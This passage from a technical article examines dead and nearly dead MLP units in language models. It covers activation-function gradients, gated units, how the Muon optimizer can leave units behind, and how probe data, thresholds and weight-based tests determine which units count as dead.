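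A silent unit can't have a match, because its activation never varies and so its correlation with any other unit is undefined. More silent units in larger OPT models would therefore lower the share of units with a match, even if nothing else changed. They can't be the whole reason the share falls with model size, since Dravid and colleagues found the same trend in vision models.

Their explanation starts from nearly the opposite assumption to Voita and colleagues'. In their mathematical model, a network always represents more features than it has units. Each of the most important features has a unit almost to itself, and the rest share units. If a network distributed its features this way, we would not expect tens of thousands of its units to be idle.

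The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The mathematical model treats all units as one pool, whereas in a real network a unit in the second layer can't use the output of the fortieth. Early layers could therefore have more units than they need while later layers have too few. But if thousands of units are silent in the same layers where others respond to several unrelated patterns, the network isn't using its units as efficiently as the model assumes, and an explanation based only on what the network needs to represent is incomplete.

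## Nearly dead units in models with GELU, SwiGLU and GeGLU

Most language models released since OPT use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Some use GELU, as GPT-2 did. Most newer ones have gated units, either SwiGLU, whose gate uses SiLU (also called Swish), or GeGLU, whose gate uses GELU. SiLU and GELU approach zero for very negative inputs without reaching it, so units usually become nearly dead rather than dead. How easily a unit becomes nearly dead depends on the activation function, the size of the unit's weights and the optimizer.

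### How much gradient gets through

GELU multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. SiLU multiplies it by the logistic function $\sigma(z)$:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For negative $z$, $\Phi$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$ and $\sigma$ only like $e^{z}$, so GELU closes much more tightly:

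| Pre-activation | GELU output | GELU slope | SiLU output | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 | −0.24 | −0.091 |
| −5 | −0.0000014 | −0.000007 | −0.033 | −0.027 |
| −10 | −8 × 10⁻²³ | −8 × 10⁻²² | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |

The slopes of GELU and SiLU are nearly equal at −2, but at −5 SiLU passes about 3,700 times as much gradient as GELU. At −10, GELU's slope rounds to zero in some 16-bit formats, which makes the unit dead in the strict sense.

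The slopes in the table are negative because both functions dip below zero before they level off. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.278 at a pre-activation of about −1.3, and GELU reaches its minimum of −0.170 at about −0.75. To the left of the minimum, the output rises toward zero as the pre-activation falls. So if a unit is in this region and a higher output would reduce the loss, gradient descent lowers its pre-activation further. If a lower output would reduce the loss, gradient descent raises the pre-activation, but only as far as the minimum.

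The example unit from the first section, with a bias of −5, illustrates the second case. Its pre-activation was −2.8, and a lower output would have reduced the loss. With ReLU, it got no gradient. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the pre-activation to about −2.63 with SiLU and about −2.76 with GELU. Repeating the SiLU step on the same input would raise the pre-activation to about −1.3, where it would stay. The small gradient keeps the unit learning but won't necessarily make its pre-activation positive again.

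The optimizer also matters, because Adam can take a full-sized step even when the gradient is tiny, as long as the gradient is steady and much larger than the constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$. Lomeli and colleagues limit the gradient's total length to 1 in training. In a model with a billion weights, a gradient of that length has a typical entry of about 0.00003. For a unit at −5 on every token, SiLU's slope reduces this to about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, which still gives an almost full-sized step, while GELU's slope reduces it to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which gives a step only 2% of full size.

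When the gradient is exactly zero, only weight decay moves the weights. *Spec2Weights* (2026) points out that an older form of decay is added to the gradient, unlike the usual form described in the first section. Adam therefore rescales the decay too, and each weight moves toward zero by about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.04 would reach zero in about 40 steps.

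### What a closed gate still contributes

A gated unit has three sets of weights: gate weights $w$, second input weights $r$ and output weights $v$. With $z = w \cdot x$, $u = r \cdot x$ and $s$ for the gate's activation function, the unit contributes

$$h\,v = s(z)\,u\,v$$

The contribution can have either sign because $u$ can. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) studied 12 models with SwiGLU or GeGLU units in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They found units that clearly behave differently from ReLU units, because a slightly negative gate reverses the sign of the unit's output. They note that people often treat the two smooth functions as essentially ReLU.

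For example, a unit with a SiLU gate input of −2 and a second value of 3 adds about −0.7 times its output weights to the residual stream. A unit could still work as a weak linear unit even if its gate input is negative on every token.

Small contributions like this can add up across a layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, studied why neighboring layers of a transformer partly cancel each other's output. When one layer's output is present in the residual stream, it shifts the next MLP layer's output slightly in the opposite direction. In ten gated models, units with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of this opposition. The figure can exceed 100% because open gates may have the reverse effect. Setting the closed gates of a single MLP layer to zero raised the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22 to +0.03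 in another.

The result means we can't treat a unit as silent just because its gate is closed. It doesn't show that near-dead units matter, though, because most of those closed gates presumably belong to units that open on other tokens.

The negative side of SiLU also seems to be what makes it better than ReLU. Lomeli and colleagues trained models whose gates used one function for negative pre-activations and the other for positive ones. These are their validation losses:

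| Negative side | Positive side | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| ReLU | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |

Using SiLU only on the negative side closed more than 90% of the gap between ReLU and SiLU at both sizes. The table doesn't show whether the gradient or the small negative outputs were responsible. The earlier random mixture of functions suggests the gradient matters more, since that model kept most of the advantage even though it ended up using ReLU alone.

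### Why a small gated unit learns slowly

A gated unit can also be near-dead with its gate neither open nor closed, simply because its weights are small. Writing $g$ again for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = s(z)\,u\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (g \cdot v)\,u\,s'(z)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = (g \cdot v)\,s(z)\,x$$

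In a SwiGLU or GeGLU unit, the gradient for each set of weights depends on the other two. The output weights learn only if the gate value and the second value are both far from zero. The gate weights learn only if the output weights and the second value are far from zero, and the second input weights learn only if the output weights and the gate value are.

If a unit's three sets of weights all have a small size $t$, then $s(z)$ and $u$ are proportional to $t$, because SiLU and GELU are both roughly $z/2$ close to zero. Each gradient is then proportional to $t^2$ and the unit's output to $t^3$. For example, if the weights are a tenth of the usual size, the gradients are about a hundredth of the usual size and the output about a thousandth. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves the same cubic rule for a SwiGLU layer in which one dimension is small in all three weight matrices.

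An ordinary ungated unit recovers from small weights more easily. It has only two sets of weights, and its gradients are proportional to $t$, so under plain gradient descent its weights take the same time to double whatever their size. For a gated unit, growth at a rate of $c\,t^2$ gives a doubling time of

$$\frac{1}{2\,c\,t}$$

A gated unit at a tenth of the usual size therefore takes ten times as long to double, even if every step favors growth.

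Weight decay can stop a small gated unit from growing at all. Decay shrinks weights of size $t$ at a rate of $\lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength. When $t$ is below $\lambda / c$, this exceeds the growth rate $c\,t^2$, so the unit shrinks toward zero even though the loss would fall if it grew. An ungated unit has no such threshold, because its growth and decay rates are both proportional to $t$.

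A unit with small weights is also less likely to be dormant than one with a closed gate. Some unusual input might open the closed gate, but no input can make a unit with tiny weights contribute much, because normalization limits the length of the vector it receives. If that length is $\sqrt d$ and the unit's three weight vectors have lengths $\lVert w \rVert$, $\lVert r \rVert$ and $\lVert v \rVert$, its contribution has length at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert r \rVert \lVert v \rVert\, d$, so a unit with tiny weights is nearly unreachable in practice.

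Adam largely offsets the slow growth because it rescales each weight's gradient. Muon, which developers now use for some of the largest language models, does not rescale each unit's gradients separately.

### How Muon can leave units behind

Keller Jordan introduced Muon in 2024 for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers. In the two matrices that hold an MLP layer's gate weights and second input weights, each row belongs to one unit. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for the whole matrix, called the momentum $M$, and splits it by singular value decomposition:

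$$M = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad \text{update} = -\eta\, U V^\top$$

The decomposition breaks $M$ into separate patterns of change, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, the singular values. Muon sets all these strengths to 1, which leaves $UV^\top$, the polar factor of $M$. (In practice it uses a faster approximation.) Weak patterns in the gradient therefore get as large an update as strong ones. This doesn't mean that every unit gets an equally large update, as a layer with three units and two inputs shows:

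| | Row of the momentum | Row of the polar factor | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (0, 0.01) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (0.01, 0) | (0.01, 0) | 0.0001 |

Units 2 and 3 have equally small gradients. Muon gives unit 2 a full-sized update because no other unit has a gradient for the second input. Unit 3 shares the first input with unit 1, whose gradient is a hundred times as large, so unit 3's update stays small. Adam would move unit 3's first weight as far as unit 1's.

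The last column shows each row's leverage, the quantity that Dewulf and colleagues, at the company Tilde Research, use to explain near-dead units under Muon. For row $i$ it is the squared length of the corresponding row of $U$, which equals the squared length of that unit's row in the polar factor:

$$\ell_i = \lVert U_i \rVert^2 = \lVert (UV^\top)_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert M_i \rVert^2}{\sigma_{\min}(M)^2}$$

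Here $\sigma_{\min}(M)$ is the smallest singular value of $M$. The bound holds because $M_i = U_i \Sigma V^\top$, and multiplying $U_i$ by $\Sigma$ makes it at least $\sigma_{\min}$ times as long. Therefore, if the smallest singular value isn't too small, a unit with a tiny gradient must get a tiny update. In the example, the smallest singular value is 0.01, so the bound for unit 3 is 1, which any leverage satisfies. If unit 2's gradient were 1 instead of 0.01, the bound for unit 3 would be 0.0001, which is its actual leverage.

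For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m > n$, the leverages add up to $n$. The average is $n/m$, or 0.25 in a layer with four times as many units as inputs. If some units have leverage far below this average, others must be above it.

This can create a feedback loop. A unit that contributes little gets a small gradient, which Muon turns into a small update, so the unit learns less than the others. Its output weights also get a small gradient, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output. Small output weights then reduce the gradient for both sets of input weights. Dewulf and colleagues suggest the step from input weights to output weights only as a hypothesis, but it follows from the gradient equations above.

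In their 340-million-parameter SwiGLU model trained with Muon, the leverages formed two peaks, one near $n/m$ and one near zero. They identify the peak near zero with dead units. The distribution hardly changed after an unstable period early in training, so units that had low leverage by the end of that period mostly kept it. The pattern was similar with squared ReLU.

To break the loop, Dewulf and colleagues tested a variant called U-NorMuon. It computes Muon's polar factor and then rescales its rows to equal length, but only for matrices with more rows than columns. This eliminated the second peak. The method forces the updates to be equal, but leverage measured from the momentum, before any rescaling, showed that the momentum's rows had also become nearly equal in length. Units that received normal updates from the start later produced normal gradients, which is good evidence that small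 updates had been keeping units nearly dead.

The output weights add some support. Muon and U-NorMuon update these weights in the same way, but the weights' leverages were uneven under Muon and roughly equal under U-NorMuon, so the difference must have come indirectly, through the units' input weights.

### Counts in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for near-dead units in two released models trained with Muon. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and GeGLU units. They froze its weights and accumulated gradient momentum for 1,000 steps on each dataset, checking the units every 100 steps. They counted a unit as dead on a dataset if it met both of these conditions:

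- Its leverage was below 1% of the average $n/m$, for both its gate weights and its second input weights.
- Its root-mean-square activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

Leverage is a squared length, so Muon would give the weights of a unit that meets the first condition an update less than a tenth of the usual length. A unit would meet the second condition if both sets of its input weights were about a fifth of their usual size, since the activation is roughly proportional to their product. Dewulf and colleagues chose these thresholds because the thresholds had accurately identified dead units in their own training runs.

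| Dataset | Dead units in Rnj-1, of 524,288 | Dead units in Laguna-XS.2's first layer, of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| High-quality web text | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| Mathematics | 5,627 | 2,338 |

Dead units make up about 1.1% of all units in Rnj-1 and 28.6% of those in Laguna-XS.2's first layer. In Rnj-1, the share is below 0.1% after layer ten, so at least nine in ten of its dead units must be in layer ten or earlier.

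Very small weights in the dead units would explain the overlap of about 99.8% between datasets, because such units can't respond strongly to any input. If most of them had normal weights and closed gates, changing from prose to code should have opened more of the gates. The sizes of the weights would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them.

Dewulf and colleagues call this check preliminary. In their own runs, they could watch a unit receive small updates throughout training, but in a finished model, a unit may also have a low gradient because it has already learned a stable feature. The activation condition is meant to exclude such units, and in Rnj-1's later layers it excluded a noticeable share of units that had low leverage but high activations.

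The later layers of Laguna-XS.2 serve as a partial control. They are mixtures of experts, which divide the MLP layer into many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Each expert has fewer units than inputs. When a matrix has fewer rows than columns and its rows are linearly independent, the rows of its polar factor all have length 1, so Muon updates every unit by the same amount. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead units in these experts, as their theory predicts.

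But the first layer differs from the others in position as well as shape. Wild and Anderson's small transformer and OPT also had many silent units in their first layers, and neither was trained with Muon. Rnj-1's later layers aren't made of narrow experts and still have almost no dead units, so shape isn't enough to cause near-death. Something else must put early-layer units at a disadvantage, which Muon may then preserve or increase. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the share of dead units depends strongly on model size and the scale of the initial weights.

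### Gated models trained with AdamW

No published count from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover every layer of a SwiGLU or GeGLU model trained with AdamW and measure the units' full output. This is a serious gap, because AdamW was the standard optimizer for such models for years. Dewulf and colleagues didn't train an AdamW model for comparison. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) already refers to "neural death in Muon", but without such a comparison, it isn't clear how much of the problem is specific to Muon. Counts from models with ReLU gates, such as those by Cetin and colleagues, are no substitute, because ReLU gates can close completely.

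The nearest evidence comes from Singh and Sajjad, who checked several released models with smooth functions alongside OPT. Meta trained one of them, Llama-2-7B, with AdamW, and the others date from before developers began using Muon for large models. Singh and Sajjad counted a unit as dead if the output of its activation function stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their text. The results below are for 16-bit weights:

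| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU, no gate | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU gate | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU gate | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU gate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For OPT, the criterion was an output of exactly zero. In Llama-2-7B, 0.05% of the first layer's 11,008 units is only about five units. On any one token, though, many of the model's gates are nearly shut. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the SiLU outputs in LLaMA-2 are close to zero. But in the layers checked, almost no gate is nearly shut on every token.

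Singh and Sajjad attribute the low counts to SiLU, which would fit its larger gradient. A smooth function doesn't prevent near-death by itself, since Phi-2's first layer has almost as many dead units as OPT's. However, the threshold makes SiLU look better than it should. A GELU unit counts as dead if its pre-activation stays below about −1.5, while a SiLU unit's has to stay below about −3.5. (Units of both kinds also count as dead if their pre-activation always stays very close to zero.) A SiLU unit whose pre-activation stayed between −3 and −2 on every token would count as alive even though its gate was always closed.

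These counts also can't be compared directly with those for Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2. Singh and Sajjad read the gate value before it is multiplied by the second value, so they would count a unit with tiny gate weights, whose gate value would always be close to zero, but miss one where only the second input weights or the output weights had shrunk to almost zero. Units with all three sets of weights close to zero, which the feedback loop would produce, must therefore be very rare in the first layers of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. This suggests that the early-layer problem in Muon-trained models isn't common to all gated models. The clearest test would be to train the same SwiGLU model with AdamW and with Muon, then count nearly dead units in both using the same definition.

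### What training gains without near-dead units

Near-dead units use memory and computation, so preventing them should help if the network can use the extra units. At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon reached a validation loss of 2.561, compared with 2.591 for Muon. This improvement of 0.030 is probably real, but it can't all be attributed to preventing near-dead units, because equalizing the rows also changes the updates of healthy units. The paper's comparison of variants also includes two runs with identical listed settings whose losses differ by 0.013, nearly half of U-NorMuon's improvement, though their learning rates or other settings may have differed.

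Aurora, the method that Dewulf and colleagues recommend, also equalizes the rows but tries to preserve the polar factor. Rescaling the rows after computing the polar factor, as U-NorMuon does, means that the patterns in the update no longer all have strength 1. Aurora instead alternates between equalizing the rows and recomputing the polar factor, usually two or three times, until the update nearly satisfies both conditions. It prevented near-death in all their experiments, as U-NorMuon did. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

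| Optimizer | 340 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| NorMuon | 45.7 | 55.1 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 |

The earlier method NorMuon also rescales rows, but in every matrix and using a running average of their past lengths. At 1.1 billion parameters, both NorMuon and U-NorMuon scored slightly below plain Muon. The differences are small and the table has no margins of error, so they don't show that rescuing units is harmful, but they are not evidence that it helps on these benchmarks.

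Aurora did better than Muon at both sizes, but at the larger size almost all of its lead comes from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. Aurora scored 38.8% on MMLU and Muon scored 29.7%, while guessing would give 25%. On the other seven benchmarks, Aurora averaged 59.8 and Muon 59.7. U-NorMuon also eliminated the near-dead units but scored only 29.1% on MMLU, so eliminating them can't be enough to explain Aurora's result. Keeping the polar factor accurate may explain it, or chance may have played a part.

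Dewulf and colleagues also varied the width of the MLP layers in the 340-million-parameter model, and Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the layers got wider. This is as expected from the feedback loop, because a wider layer has more units sharing the same total leverage. But they compared only the losses of Aurora and Muon. Running U-NorMuon at each width and counting the near-dead units under Muon would show whether those units cause the growing gap.

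## How the probe data decides which units count as dead

Every count in the last two sections depends on a probe dataset, the text that researchers run through a model to see which units fire. A unit that never fires on the probe dataset may still fire on other text. Statistics can put an upper bound on how often it fires on text of the same kind, but proving that it never fires requires analyzing the model's weights.

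### The limit on a silent unit's firing rate

Suppose a unit fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent on all $n$ tokens of a probe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. These are the limits for three probes from earlier sections:

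| Probe | Tokens | Upper limit on firing rate | Firings this allows over the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild and Anderson | 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 3 million in 8.2 billion tokens |
| Cetin and colleagues | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 90,000 in 30 billion tokens |
| Voita and colleagues | 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 27,000 in 180 billion tokens |

For OPT, the firing-rate limit is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the training batches held two million tokens each, a unit firing at that rate would fire in about a quarter of the batches and get a gradient each time, so it could easily be silent on the probe without being dead.

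The limit is a worst case for a single unit, and most silent units probably fire less often. A second probe of the same size would show how much less often. A unit that fires $m$ times per probe on average stays silent with probability $e^{-m}$, which is 5% for $m = 3$ and 99% for $m = 0.01$. If 99% of the silent units stayed silent on the second probe, the average silent unit would have about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of that size.

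On average, the number of silent units that fire on a second probe is no larger than the number that fired exactly once on the first. If a unit's firing count on each probe is an independent Poisson variable with mean $m$, the chance that it is silent on the first and fires on the second is $e^{-m}(1 - e^{-m})$. This is never more than $m e^{-m}$, the chance that it fires exactly once on the first. Publishing the number of units that fired exactly once next to the count of silent units would show how complete that count is.

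Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, ran a similar check on small image classifiers. They listed the ReLU units that were always off or always on for the training images, then checked those units on the test images. About 0.6% of the listed units changed their behavior on CIFAR-10, and about 1.2% did on MNIST and on CIFAR-100. This is a favorable case, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and are independent of one another.

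### Tokens from the same text

Tokens in a text are not independent. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that OPT repeatedly activates the same units within a passage, so a unit that responds to a rare topic may fire many times in one text and never in the next thousand.

Suppose the 20 million tokens come from 10,000 texts of 2,000 tokens each. The rule of three then applies to texts, and a silent unit could still fire in up to 3 of every 10,000. If it fires $k$ times in each of those texts, the limit on its firing rate per token becomes

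$$p \approx \frac{3k}{n}$$

For $k = 20$, this limit is 1 in 330,000, no better than a million independent tokens would give. A unit within that limit could still fire 540,000 times over OPT's training. Many short texts are therefore better than a few long ones for finding units that respond to rare topics.

Limited sampling may also explain some of the inactive features in sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a model's activations into separate features. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on about 400 million tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. At least 39% of the features were inactive, even with a method designed to prevent this. They attribute this partly to the training text, which may have been too short to activate highly specialized features. But they infer this from the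 features that stayed inactive despite their method, and didn't test it by training on more text.

### Subject, language and position

The rule of three also assumes that the probe is a random sample of the text in question, so it doesn't apply to kinds of text that the probe lacks. Voita and colleagues counted dead units using about four times as much text as in their other experiments, and from more subjects, but none of their sources is a collection of Chinese or Arabic text.

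The best-known demonstration that probe data can mislead comes from BERT, an older language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined single coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. The sentences with the highest values for coordinate 221 differed by source. In questions from the website Quora, they were about what songs mean; in Wikipedia passages, events on particular dates; and in novels, people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Across four datasets, the 25 coordinates in the study showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

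Part of the study's explanation also applies to silent MLP units, although these coordinates are not MLP units and the study is about what they respond to, rather than whether they respond. Sentences from each dataset occupied a region of the vector space distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually tell which dataset a sentence came from. An MLP unit fires on one side of a flat boundary. If all the film reviews fall on the inactive side and some legal texts fall on the active side, the unit will count as silent when the probe data contains only film reviews.

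Languages can differ in the same way. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) looks for units that specialize in one language, using up to 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. It computes each unit's average activation and 90th percentile. The percentile can't distinguish a rarely firing unit from a dead one, because a ReLU unit that fires on 5% of the tokens in a language also has a 90th percentile of zero.

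The number of units counted as dead may also depend on whether the probe text was in the model's training data. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) compares how often units fire on training text and on other text, and uses the difference to detect what a model was trained on. If some units respond mainly to memorized passages, held-out text would tend not to activate them, and they could be counted as dead.

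A unit's activity can also depend on a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found OPT units that fire only at the first few positions, regardless of the text, and others that fire only within certain ranges of positions. A probe dataset of 128-token pieces can't activate a unit that fires only after position 1,000, however many pieces it contains.

In OPT, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The begin-of-text token always comes first, so it produces the same vector in every text, and 10,000 texts provide only one distinct test of it. Voita and colleagues report that this token causes most of the activations of many units. A unit that fires on nothing else will count as live if the probe includes the token and as silent otherwise. Neither label fits well, because the unit fires and can receive a gradient but adds the same vector to the residual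 stream every time, so its output carries no information about the text.

### The threshold for firing

For a ReLU unit, researchers can simply check whether the output is exactly zero. For smooth and gated units they have to choose a threshold, and published thresholds disagree even about clear-cut cases. Here are three invented gated units that behave the same way on every token, in a layer whose median output size is 0.4:

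| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | −0.2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Second value | 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Output | −0.6 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Silent if always exactly zero | no | no | no |
| Silent if never positive | **yes** | no | no |
| Silent if gate value stays within ±0.1 | no | **yes** | no |
| Silent if output stays below 5% of the median | no | **yes** | **yes** |

*Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) counts a unit as activated whenever its value is positive, including in Llama models with SwiGLU units. Unit A never activates by that rule, although it contributes far more than the other two units. Singh and Sajjad use the ±0.1 range. Dewulf and colleagues apply the 5% threshold as one of two conditions. The 5% threshold comes closest to measuring a unit's contribution because it uses the full output, but it ignores the length of the output weights. *Identifying Pre-training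 Data in LLMs* leaves the threshold adjustable.

A relative threshold also makes each unit's label depend on the rest of its layer. If the other units become less active and the median falls from 0.4 to 0.02, units B and C no longer count as silent, even though their own activations have not changed.

### Agreement between datasets

Comparing results from several datasets helps guard against a misleading probe. In Rnj-1, for example, the sets of dead units found with four datasets overlapped by about 99.8%, which made it unlikely that many of these units respond to only one subject. The overlap would also be lower if the units merely fired rarely. A unit that fires once per probe on average has a 37% chance of being silent on any one probe, so most such units that were silent on the first probe would fire on a second.

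But a unit can look dead on several datasets because they all lack the text that would activate it. Four English datasets can't reveal a unit that responds only to Thai, and none of them will contain an attacker's secret trigger phrase. The datasets may also share a text length or a way of handling the begin-of-text token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that consistent behaviour means more when the examples come from several parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, but accepts that the illusion found in BERT could still occur.

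Splitting a probe into subjects also loosens the upper limit on a unit's firing rate within each subject. If a unit is silent on four datasets of five million tokens each, one per subject, the limit is 3 in 20 million for an even mixture of the four but 3 in 5 million for any single subject.

### A test that uses only the weights

A unit's weights are sometimes enough to prove that it is unreachable, which no amount of text can do. The first section relied on normalization limiting the length of a unit's input. LayerNorm, which OPT uses, allows a tighter limit.

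LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's $d$ entries from each entry and rescales the result to a vector $u$ of length $\sqrt d$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. As *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) points out, a small constant in the formula can make $u$ slightly shorter than $\sqrt d$ but never longer. With gain $\gamma$ and shift $s$, the pre-activation of a unit with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ is

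$$z = w \cdot (\gamma \odot u + s) + b = (\gamma \odot w) \cdot u + w \cdot s + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $u$ add up to zero, so subtracting the average from the entries of $\gamma \odot w$ doesn't change the product. Call the result $\tilde w$. A dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so

$$z \le \sqrt d\,\lVert \tilde w \rVert + w \cdot s + b$$

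If the right-hand side is zero or less, no input can activate the unit.

Removing the average can determine whether a unit is able to fire. The example unit from the first section has weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, which have length 1. With the milder bias of $-1$, a gain of 1 and no shift, its limit without removing the average is $1.41 - 1 = 0.41$, so it might fire. Removing the weights' average of 0.7 leaves $(-0.1, 0.1)$, which has length 0.14. The limit is then $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, so the unit is unreachable after LayerNorm.

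This case is extreme because LayerNorm leaves only two possible directions when the input has two entries. For a realistic size of $d = 4{,}096$ and $\lVert \tilde w \rVert = 0.5$, the first term is $64 \times 0.5 = 32$, so the bound proves that the unit is unreachable only if the constant terms $w \cdot s + b$ are $-32$ or lower.

A unit can be silent on a probe even when its constant terms are much closer to zero than $-32$. If $u$ points in a random direction, the first part of the pre-activation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With constant terms of $-2.8$, the unit would fire about once in 90 million tokens, so it would probably be silent on the 20 million tokens of the OPT probe. Between $-2.8$ and $-32$, a unit can easily be silent on a probe of that size even though the test proves nothing about it. Real inputs don't point in random directions, so the $-2.8$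 figure is only a rough guide.

The test needs no text and very little computation, but no published study appears to have applied it to OPT. It would give a lower bound on the number of unreachable units, though that bound might be very small.

Many newer models use RMSNorm, and their MLP units have no biases. RMSNorm skips both the subtraction and the shift. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes what remains as a projection onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, followed by the gain. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, which is still centered at the origin, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows. Without constant terms, the limit is

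$$z \le \sqrt d\,\lVert \gamma \odot w \rVert$$

This is positive unless every entry of $\gamma \odot w$ is zero, so the test can never prove that such a unit is unreachable.

Whether the unit can fire then depends on which vectors the earlier layers can produce, and those vectors may cover only a small part of the ellipsoid. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the vectors in trained models have, on average, almost no component along the direction in which all entries are equal. This held even for models with RMSNorm, which doesn't remove that component. The average describes the model's usual inputs but can't rule out exceptions.

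For small networks, Serra and colleagues determine exactly whether any valid input can switch a unit on. They write the whole network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and use a solver to search for such an input. If the solver proves that none exists, the unit is unreachable. They point out that this is much harder than proving that a unit can switch on, which takes only one example.

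Their method handles image classifiers with up to five layers of 100 units or two layers of 800. In networks trained without a penalty on the size of the weights, they could remove almost no units without changing the network's output on at least one valid input. With a penalty mild enough to leave accuracy unchanged, they could remove about 20% of the units in sufficiently large MNIST classifiers. That 20% includes some units that are always on, which can be merged with others.

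They say the method can't handle very large networks. A transformer would also need different equations, since attention and normalization aren't piecewise linear.

### Searching for an input that activates a unit

One input that activates a unit is enough to show that the unit is reachable, so a direct approach is to search for such an input. *DeepXplore* (2017) did this to test image classifiers, altering images so that more of a network's units would activate. The search is much harder for text because a program can change text only by replacing whole tokens, whereas it can change an image by small amounts.

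Optimizing inputs can reveal responses that a probe dataset misses. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a unit that seemed to respond to horse racing, based on a search through existing text. Optimized inputs showed that it also responds to motorbike racing.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) applied this idea to MLP units in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. The method starts with random 12-token prompts. For each position in a prompt, it uses the gradient to pick 512 promising replacement tokens. It then tries 32 single-token replacements per prompt and keeps the best results. After 300 rounds, it produces a set of prompts that balance high activation against natural-sounding text in different ways.

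One unit, which responds to phrases such as "for example", reached higher activations on these prompts than on any of 500 million tokens from the Pile. The search also found triggers that rarely occur in normal text, including the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations of several phrases with the same meaning. But the search was unreliable because it often got stuck where no single replacement helped. In 60 runs on this unit from different starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

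Later studies improved the method but also confirmed the problem. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, had a second language model suggest rewritten prompts, since a stuck search may need to change several tokens at once. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared four search methods on 486 sparse autoencoder features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Their own method found a stronger activation than the standard gradient search for 70% of the features. The gradient was a poor guide to which replacements would help, because those it ranked near the top were only slightly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, though they produced more of the large improvements.

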